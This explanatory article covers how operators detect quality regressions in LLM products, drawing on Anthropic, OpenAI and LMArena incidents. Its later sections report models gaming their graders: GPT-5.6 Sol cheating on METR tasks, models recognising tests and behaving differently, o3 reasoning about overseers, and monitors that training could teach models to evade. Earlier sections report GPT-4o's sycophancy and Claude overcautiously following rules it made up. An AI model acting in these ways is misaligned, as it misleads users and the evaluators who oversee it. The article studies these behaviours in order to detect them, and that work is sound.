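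The second bug, which corrupted outputs, began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or a program an obvious syntax error. An early status notice, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, described a 56.5-hour decline in Claude Opus 4.1 and the same problem in Opus 4. The dates match those of the output corruption, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, five days after the decline in Opus 4.1 ended. An operator that finds a fault in one model should immediately check the others that run on the same software.

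The remaining bug affected how tokens were selected. Some of Anthropic's calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Switching on debugging tools could change the outcome, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

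Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The evaluations also missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a model writes a syntax error and corrects it after seeing the error message, it still completes the task. The completion rate then stays the same, although a count of corrections per task would rise.

The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

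### How a fault disappears in the total

Suppose a similar routing error affects 0.8% of the bank's requests. Anthropic did not publish how often misrouted requests failed, so assume that half of them do and that correctly routed requests fail at the usual 2%. The overall failure rate is then 0.008 × 0.5 + 0.992 × 0.02, or about 2.4%. To detect this rise by comparing two windows, the bank needs about 23,000 conversations in each, or nearly six days of samples, if its metric is error-free. With its policy judge, it needs about 80,000 in each.

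The table shows how much the answer depends on the share of traffic affected and on the assumed failure rate.

| Share of requests affected | Assumed failure rate among them | Overall failure rate | Conversations needed per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's service) | 50% | 2.09% | 420,000 |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 50% | 2.38% | 23,000 |
| 0.8% | 10% | 2.06% | 760,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 50% | 9.68% | 140 |
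| 16% | 10% | 3.28% | 2,500 |

If the 16% rate from the worst hour had lasted, the bank would have noticed within a day under either assumption. At 0.8%, a fault that ruins one affected answer in ten would take half a year to detect.

A provider that records the server type in each trace can find the same fault almost at once. In a sample of 4,000 requests, about 32 went to the wrong servers, and 16 of those failed, when fewer than one failure would be normal. Ten misrouted requests are enough to detect the fault. An alarm set at three failures in ten goes off 95% of the time if half of the requests fail, and less than 0.1% of the time if 2% do. The failure rate will be lower if the servers also handle long requests that belong there. With equal numbers of both, it is 26%, still far above the normal 2%. The bank can't use this method because it doesn't know which server handled its request.

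If the provider doesn't know which slice to look at, it can sample users instead of requests. Suppose it scores all 20 requests from each of 200 users, again 4,000 in total, and raises an alarm if any user has at least five failures. At a failure rate of 2%, about four users in 100,000 have that many by chance, so the risk of a false alarm among the 200 sampled is 0.8% a day. Suppose also that routing is so sticky that 0.8% of users get every answer from the wrong server. The provider then has an 80% chance of detecting the error on the first day. Anthropic's routing was less sticky than this, and some users have more failures because their tasks are harder, so the real advantage would be smaller.

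### March and April 2026: three product changes

In the second incident, quality declined even though the models and the API worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the decline to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they again looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

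On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

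Anthropic's internal evaluations did show a loss of quality in this case, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts it among the problems they failed to catch. Anthropic misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, which is the same kind of mistake as choosing the wrong weights for a composite score.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also caches the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. Anthropic wanted to save users some of the cost of resuming old sessions by deleting older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. The bug caused the software to delete it again at every later turn, so the model kept working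 with less and less access to the reasons for its earlier actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. When the company later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the surrounding code to review, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

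Resuming an idle session was routine for some users, though Anthropic describes it as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. He had 11 open the day he wrote and had closed dozens more earlier that week. A test set with only fresh sessions would have left out most of his work.

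On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

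Some users found signs of the decline in their own records. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. An operator doesn't need to know the correct answer to any task to count how often a model reads a file before editing it. The audit can't show how much each of the three changes contributed to the decline, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of the audit's claims.

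InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who claimed that the length limits remained after Anthropic withdrew them. The user wrote a program to counteract the instructions and reported better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person and the wording the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differs from the instruction Anthropic published.

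### How many runs reveal a three-point drop

Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or say whether the 3% was a drop in percentage points. Suppose a version without the length instruction passes 80% of test runs and a version with it passes 77%. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, the comparison needs

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

runs of each version. If the drop was relative, from 80% to 77.6%, it needs about 4,500. With 500 runs of each version, the chance of detecting a three-point drop is only about 21%, so several weeks of tests could easily have missed it.

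Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of runs because the difficulty of the prompts no longer adds noise. Let b be the share of prompts that only the old version passes and c the share that only the new version passes. The drop is b − c, and the number of prompts needed is

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 6.5% and c is 3.5%, the comparison needs about 860 prompts, each run once with each version. The saving depends on how consistent the answers are. If the two versions' outcomes on a prompt were unrelated, b would be 18.4% and c 15.4%, and the comparison would again need about 2,900 prompts. Repeating each prompt and averaging the results reduces the random part of the disagreement between versions.

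Broadening a suite also produces more false alarms. Suppose Anthropic had run 20 evaluations with 500 separate runs of each version. Even if the instruction were harmless, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one evaluation showed a drop of three points or more. The chance that at least one evaluation showed such a drop in both models would be about 24%, if the results were independent. A drop on the same evaluation in both models is therefore better evidence than a drop in one, but not proof. Withdrawing the instruction at once was still sensible, because a line about length is easy to restore if a larger test shows it is harmless.

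### Which check would have caught which fault

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 incident, it promised to test every system prompt change on a broad suite for each model and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also promised that more staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would gradually roll out any change that might reduce quality, with a soak period (a minimum time the change must run before the rollout continues).

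None of these measures covers all six faults. For each fault, the table lists the check that seems most likely to have caught it, judging from Anthropic's accounts, and one that could easily have missed it.

| Fault | Most promising check | Check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Live scores by server type and request length | Tests that send each server only the requests meant for it |
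| Output corruption | Rule for unexpected characters, first on a canary release | Average quality of all answers |
| Token-selection bug | Comparison with an exact calculation at live batch sizes | A single rerun of a failed prompt |
| Lower default effort | Gradual rollout, comparing users' reactions between groups | More tests of task success |
| Deleted reasoning | Soak period with sessions left idle for over an hour | Any test that uses only fresh sessions |
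| Length instruction | Many paired prompts, with and without the line | A few hundred unpaired runs |

Anthropic adopted the check for unexpected characters in 2025. It has to allow for translations and other requests that call for a different alphabet.

Continuous evaluation on production systems could have caught the routing error, but only if the scores were separated by server. If Anthropic had sent 500 test prompts a night through the same entry point as customers' requests, about four would have gone to the wrong servers. Two more prompts than usual would have failed, too few to notice in the overall score.

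Anthropic was already using canary releases in 2025. A canary release prevents dilution when a new version affects every request it handles, because the operator can score those requests separately. It helps less when the fault occurs only under rare conditions. If users resume 10% of sessions after an hour's pause, and half of those sessions then fail because of the deleted reasoning, the failure rate in the canary group is 6.8% instead of 2%. Detecting that difference takes about 280 sessions per group. But a canary release that lasts 45 minutes contains no sessions resumed after an hour, so it would pass however many users it included.

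A soak period therefore has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. If customers ask about interest payments mostly at the end of the month, a one-week soak period in the middle of the month barely tests a change to how the bank's assistant explains them. The operator can also create the conditions that trigger the fault, for example by pausing test sessions for an hour.

A cost metric might have revealed the deleted reasoning sooner than a quality score. The bug caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. The share of text served from the cache in resumed sessions should have fallen sharply, and software can measure that share exactly on all traffic without a judge model.

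### Similar faults at OpenAI

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar incident with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The team began investigating after public complaints, although neither its own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. It extended its feedback command to link each report to the servers and hardware involved, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained models to predict, from request details such as software version and hardware, whether users would keep using Codex. Both the evaluations and the models pointed to slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the team removed.

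The investigation also found a bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Another problem was compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that quality fell with each compaction in a session, and more sessions were using compaction. A fixed test of short sessions would not show this decline, because it comes from a change in how people use the product. The team found no single large fault and concluded that several smaller ones had combined with changes in use.

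The investigation missed a fault that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025, which Fitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure altered the settings that Codex passed to other programs it started. Fitch notes that this produced no obvious error messages and occurred only in released versions on certain computers. He reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release. This is Fitch's account of his own finding, but it links to the public code and the fix.

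In September 2026, users complained about GPT-6 Astra in Codex soon after its launch. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), the product lead said that working with users had helped the team find several faults. Some misconfigured engines had measurably degraded the small share of traffic they handled. An optional experiment in managing long conversations, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. OpenAI removed the engines and ended the experiment.

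Slicing also helped OpenAI trace ChatGPT's strange but harmless habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No evaluation had flagged the increase. OpenAI found it while checking for verbal tics, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The check included "goblin" because a researcher had noticed a few mentions. Months later, an analysis showed that the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

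The slice led OpenAI to a reward used in training the Nerdy personality, but it didn't show how far the habit of mentioning goblins had spread. GPT-5.5 never had this personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

### User reports as a detector

User reports reveal unforeseen problems and can give engineers access to conversations that privacy rules would otherwise prevent them from reading. But as with any other overall metric, a problem that affects a small share of conversations may barely change the total number of reports.

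Suppose a provider handles 100,000 conversations a day, like the bank, and users report 2% of failures and 0.1% of sound conversations. On a normal day it gets 40 reports of failures and 98 of sound conversations, or 138 in total. Under the earlier assumptions, the routing error raises the total to about 145. That increase of 7 is well within the ordinary daily variation of about 12. If each report records the server type, however, the provider can see that the 800 misrouted conversations produced about eight reports instead of the usual one. This is why linking feedback to hardware was so useful to OpenAI.

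Comparing slices on the same day also reduces the effect of publicity. When news of a decline spreads, people report problems they would otherwise have ignored, and the number of reports rises even if quality stays the same. Users don't know which server answered them, so publicity should raise the reports from every server by a similar proportion.

A provider that dismisses reports can lose users' trust. During the 2026 incident, Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints from users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. But complaints don't always mean the provider has changed anything. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse over time. The company denied making significant changes to released models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

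Reports also depend on somebody watching. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people working interactively notice a decline and adjust, while in an automated process the damage may not show up until several tasks later.

Users notice problems better than they explain them. In November 2026, some accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports the company's denial. Anthropic attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude keeps following rules it has made up during long tasks. It also acknowledged an error during the first two days of Claude Fable 5 and deliberate limits on some research abilities in Fable 5.2.

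Some accusers cited the model's admissions of fault. Drew Breunig, a company founder, objected that questioning the model proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a bad session, even when its decision was right. An engineer investigating such a report should rerun the task from the stored trace, with the same versions and settings, and compare the result with one from an earlier version.

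## When metrics become targets

In the incidents above, the metrics were too coarse or covered the wrong cases. A metric can also stop working because people or a training process optimize it. At the bank, the number of requests for a human agent is a useful sign of quality. But if managers tell the product team to halve it, the team can make the handover button harder to find. Requests then fall while the failure rate stays at 2%.

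The problem with turning metrics into targets is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

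Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. In the simplest model, a metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the option with the best score also favors options whose noise happened to improve their scores. Suppose the bank tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, whose true failure rates average 2% with a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points. Even with an error-free metric, scoring 4,000 conversations per version leaves a sampling error of about 0.22 points. On average, the winner appears to have a failure rate of 1.44%, but its true rate is about 1.75%.

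Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of metric avoids this effect, because every inexact metric has some noise. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest variant to deal with, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the bank should expect only 45% of the apparent gain to be real, and it can score the winner again on fresh conversations.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Suppose answers with higher groundedness scores have usually been better, and nearly all past scores were between 0.70 and 0.95. Engineers then tune the assistant until it scores 1.00. It now copies whole passages from the policy documents, so the documents support every claim, but the answers are unusable because they never explain which rule applies to the customer.

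Occasional large errors in a metric can make it harmful to select hard for high scores, even without such a change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A judge model that is usually about right but sometimes gives full marks to nonsense is close to this case. The bank should therefore read some of its highest-scoring answers as well as its lowest.

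In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal, as with the handover button. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automated scorer may learn to reward length, even though padding an answer doesn't improve it.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the bank paid a contractor for each outdated document removed from the assistant's collection, the contractor could earn more by first adding outdated copies.

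### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

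OpenAI trains such updates in two steps. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. In the second step, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

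Adding user ratings to a model's training reward can encourage flattery even when the primary signal penalises it. In a hypothetical example, suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary score by 0.04 and raises its user rating by 0.10. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, flattery changes the total by 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.04 = −0.012, so training discourages it. If they make up 40%, the change is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.04 = +0.016, so training encourages it. The switch happens when ratings make up about 29% of the reward, even though flattery still lowers the primary score by 0.04.

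Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also try out each new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their unease alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

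The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with every update, even small ones.

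### What was missing and what was optimised

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Comparing the Model Spec with the list of release tests would have revealed the gap. A sycophancy test would have been useful even if OpenAI had never trained on ratings, because another change could also have made the model too agreeable.

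OpenAI did have user ratings. It rewarded the model for good ratings during training, then counted ratings as evidence of quality in the A/B test. The test also covered side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but these came from the same users and could improve with flattery too. Removing ratings from the reward would have made them a more independent check but not a measure of sycophancy, since users may like a flattering answer whether or not the model was trained to give it.

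Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the sycophancy of OpenAI's model to a reward that was too easy to over-optimise and a training process that had grown more complex faster than the tests had. He suspects OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and used its predictions as the reward. He rejects the view, held by some respected people in his circles, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He says the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not concerned with user retention. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) expected no easy fix, because fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies train models.

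A later New York Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, blames management more. It reports that ChatGPT's daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement.

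This conflicts with OpenAI's account that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the newspaper is right, the company had correctly identified the problem before the release, and the lack of a sycophancy metric explains less of the failure. Lambert could still be right that nobody set out to train a flattering model, because managers can choose a version for its return rate without knowing what made it so popular.

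The investigation also identified nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. The April update was live for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. The version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

### Teams judged by their dashboards

A team can improve its numbers without changing the product. Suppose customers abandon 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 daily conversations halfway through, and 500 of these are failures. If the product team stops counting abandoned conversations, the failure rate falls from 2% to 1,500/95,000, or about 1.6%. The decision may be defensible, since it's hard to judge an unfinished conversation. But a team whose bonus depends on the failure rate is likely to prefer definitions that lower it. The bank can reduce this risk by having another department set the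 definitions and by reporting results under both the old and new definitions when one changes.

### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

LMArena's Chatbot Arena ranks models on a public leaderboard using visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

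This is another example of regressional Goodhart. Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score overstates their quality by an average of 1.5 standard errors with ten versions and 2.0 with 27. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

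LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap, so the difference in their scores may be due to chance. That is correct, but a provider still benefits if it can pick the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The identical models had standard errors of about 11 points, which would give the best of 27 equally good versions an average advantage of 22 points. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. The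 advantage therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version receives, and LMArena is right that it shrinks as new votes arrive.

New votes remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck, so if the chosen version is better than the others, it keeps its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because the leaderboard helps providers find their best model. But the leaderboard may then compare the best of one company's 27 versions with another company's only entry. LMArena says that every provider may submit as many versions as its capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's initial reply on social media did not address the incentive to submit many versions and hide the weaker results.

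Companies also receive data from the leaderboard that they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this does not show an equal gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a judge model. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

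Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit how many private versions a provider can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. A customer comparing providers can ask each one how many versions it tested and which results it left out.

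### Models that exploit the scorer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* assumed that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their scorers deliberately, but warned that later models might. By 2026, such manipulation was a practical problem for evaluators. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating.

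METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its usual software.

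| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three methods solves the problem. Counting cheating as success rewards the wrong ability. Counting it as failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and any cheating METR missed still counts as success. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

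METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but this judgement relies partly on scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The bank would face the same choice if it let its assistant close complaints on its own and scored the assistant on the share it closed. Suppose the assistant resolves 60 of 100 complaints, closes 20 without resolving them, and leaves 20 open. Its success rate is 60% if the bank counts the improper closures as failures, 75% if it excludes them, and 80% if it counts them as successes. The bank should publish the number of improper closures next to whichever rate it uses.

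### Models that recognise a test

A test result can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 4% of the rest. If it correctly classifies 95% of test prompts and wrongly classifies 5% of live prompts as tests, its failure rate is 1.15% in the test and 3.85% in use.

There is good evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested and that this can affect their behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models during training. While OpenAI trained o3 to become more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. More recent models also reasoned increasingly about how graders and overseers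 worked. Such reasoning accompanied both good and bad behaviour and is not harmful in itself.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, said it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model showed strong awareness of being tested, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in a forum post by Ivanov. Forkast reports that Apollo found explicit mentions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or just wrote about them less.

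### Defences and what they cost

A held-out metric is one that an operator doesn't use in training, tuning or staff targets. The bank could reserve a second judge model and 500 labelled conversations that the people who write the assistant's instructions never see. If the main judge's scores improve and the held-out scores don't, the engineers have probably tuned the assistant to the main judge.

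Repeated use weakens this protection. Suppose a flawed version has a 10% chance of passing the held-out check by luck. If engineers try ten flawed versions and release any that passes, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. The bank therefore has to limit the number of attempts or collect new conversations. Each detail it gives engineers about a failure also makes the next result less independent. Keeping the prompts secret, however, prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private evaluation, in which an organisation hides some or all of how it tests models.

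Rotating the tests makes it harder to tune a system to particular prompts, but also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose the bank replaces 125 of its 500 test prompts each month. If its assistant passes 80% of the old prompts and 70% of the new ones, the overall score falls by 2.5 percentage points even though the assistant is unchanged. To avoid a false alarm, the bank must also run the previous version of the assistant on the 125 new prompts, which makes the test about 25% more expensive.

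Tests built from real traffic are much harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method, which removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the replacements for problems. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

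OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to estimate how often each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. It registered its predictions for one model in advance and made the rest retrospectively. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about tenfold. When a behaviour's frequency changed substantially, the method still predicted the new rate better than OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts did.

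Replayed traffic is a poor way to find rare failures. A million conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million, so operators still need tests designed to provoke such failures. Old conversations also may not reflect how people use a new model. Privacy also limits what operators can replay. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. If engineers train a model on the replayed conversations, those conversations no longer provide an independent check.

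Human audits can catch problems that nobody has turned into a metric, as OpenAI's testers partly did in 2025. If the bank's staff read 200 random conversations a week, they have an 87% chance each week of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. They should judge the answers before seeing any automated scores, and someone has to be able to act on a vague concern. The bank could require an investigation whenever two testers independently object, and have any manager who overrides them write down why. Giving every tester a veto would block many good releases.

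An operator can also keep monitors out of training. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, but METR reports that the company avoids training against it. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, and said it could become more concerned if much less were visible in later models.

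A developer that keeps its monitor out of training can't use its clearest evidence of misbehaviour to correct the model directly, though it can still fix the bugs in training tasks that rewarded cheating. This separation is also hard to maintain, because developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve the model's scores on them, which may favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. In an OpenAI test of whether o3 would falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between an intermediate stage of training and release. Written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

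### When another metric helps

Adding a metric makes gaming harder if shortcuts that improve the existing metric make the new one worse. Suppose a bank's target is to reduce requests for a human agent. To meet it, the team could hide the handover button, or the assistant could start telling customers that their problem is solved when it isn't.

| Added metric | If the button is hard to find | If the assistant gives false reassurance |
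|---|---|---|
| Customer's tone at the end | Worse | Better |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Worse | Better |
| Answer agrees with current policy | Unchanged | Worse |
| Customer contacts the bank again within a week | Worse | Worse |

Tone and ratings would reveal the hidden button but make false reassurance look like an improvement. Tracking both adds little, because the two metrics respond alike to each shortcut. Counting repeat contacts would reveal both shortcuts, but the bank would have to link its telephone and chat records and wait a week for the result.

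A gate on repeat contacts would stop the team from accepting a few more of them in return for a large drop in requests for an agent, but it would also give the team a reason to discourage customers from calling back. The bank can set the gate and make another department responsible for the telephone line, so that the team that benefits from fewer calls cannot make calling harder.

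## Testing a provider's model from outside

Even if the bank scores its assistant every day, it may not know whether its provider has changed the model, because the API returns only text. The bank can use that text to investigate three claims, which people often confuse.

| Claim | What the bank has to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs have changed | Today's answers with earlier answers to the same prompts | Answers get shorter but stay correct |
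| The quality has changed | Grades of today's answers with grades of earlier ones | The share of answers with a wrong fee doubles |
| The model is not the one advertised | The API's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model | The provider has served a cheaper model since the first day, so nothing changes over time |

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-discussed outside test, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. On this task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

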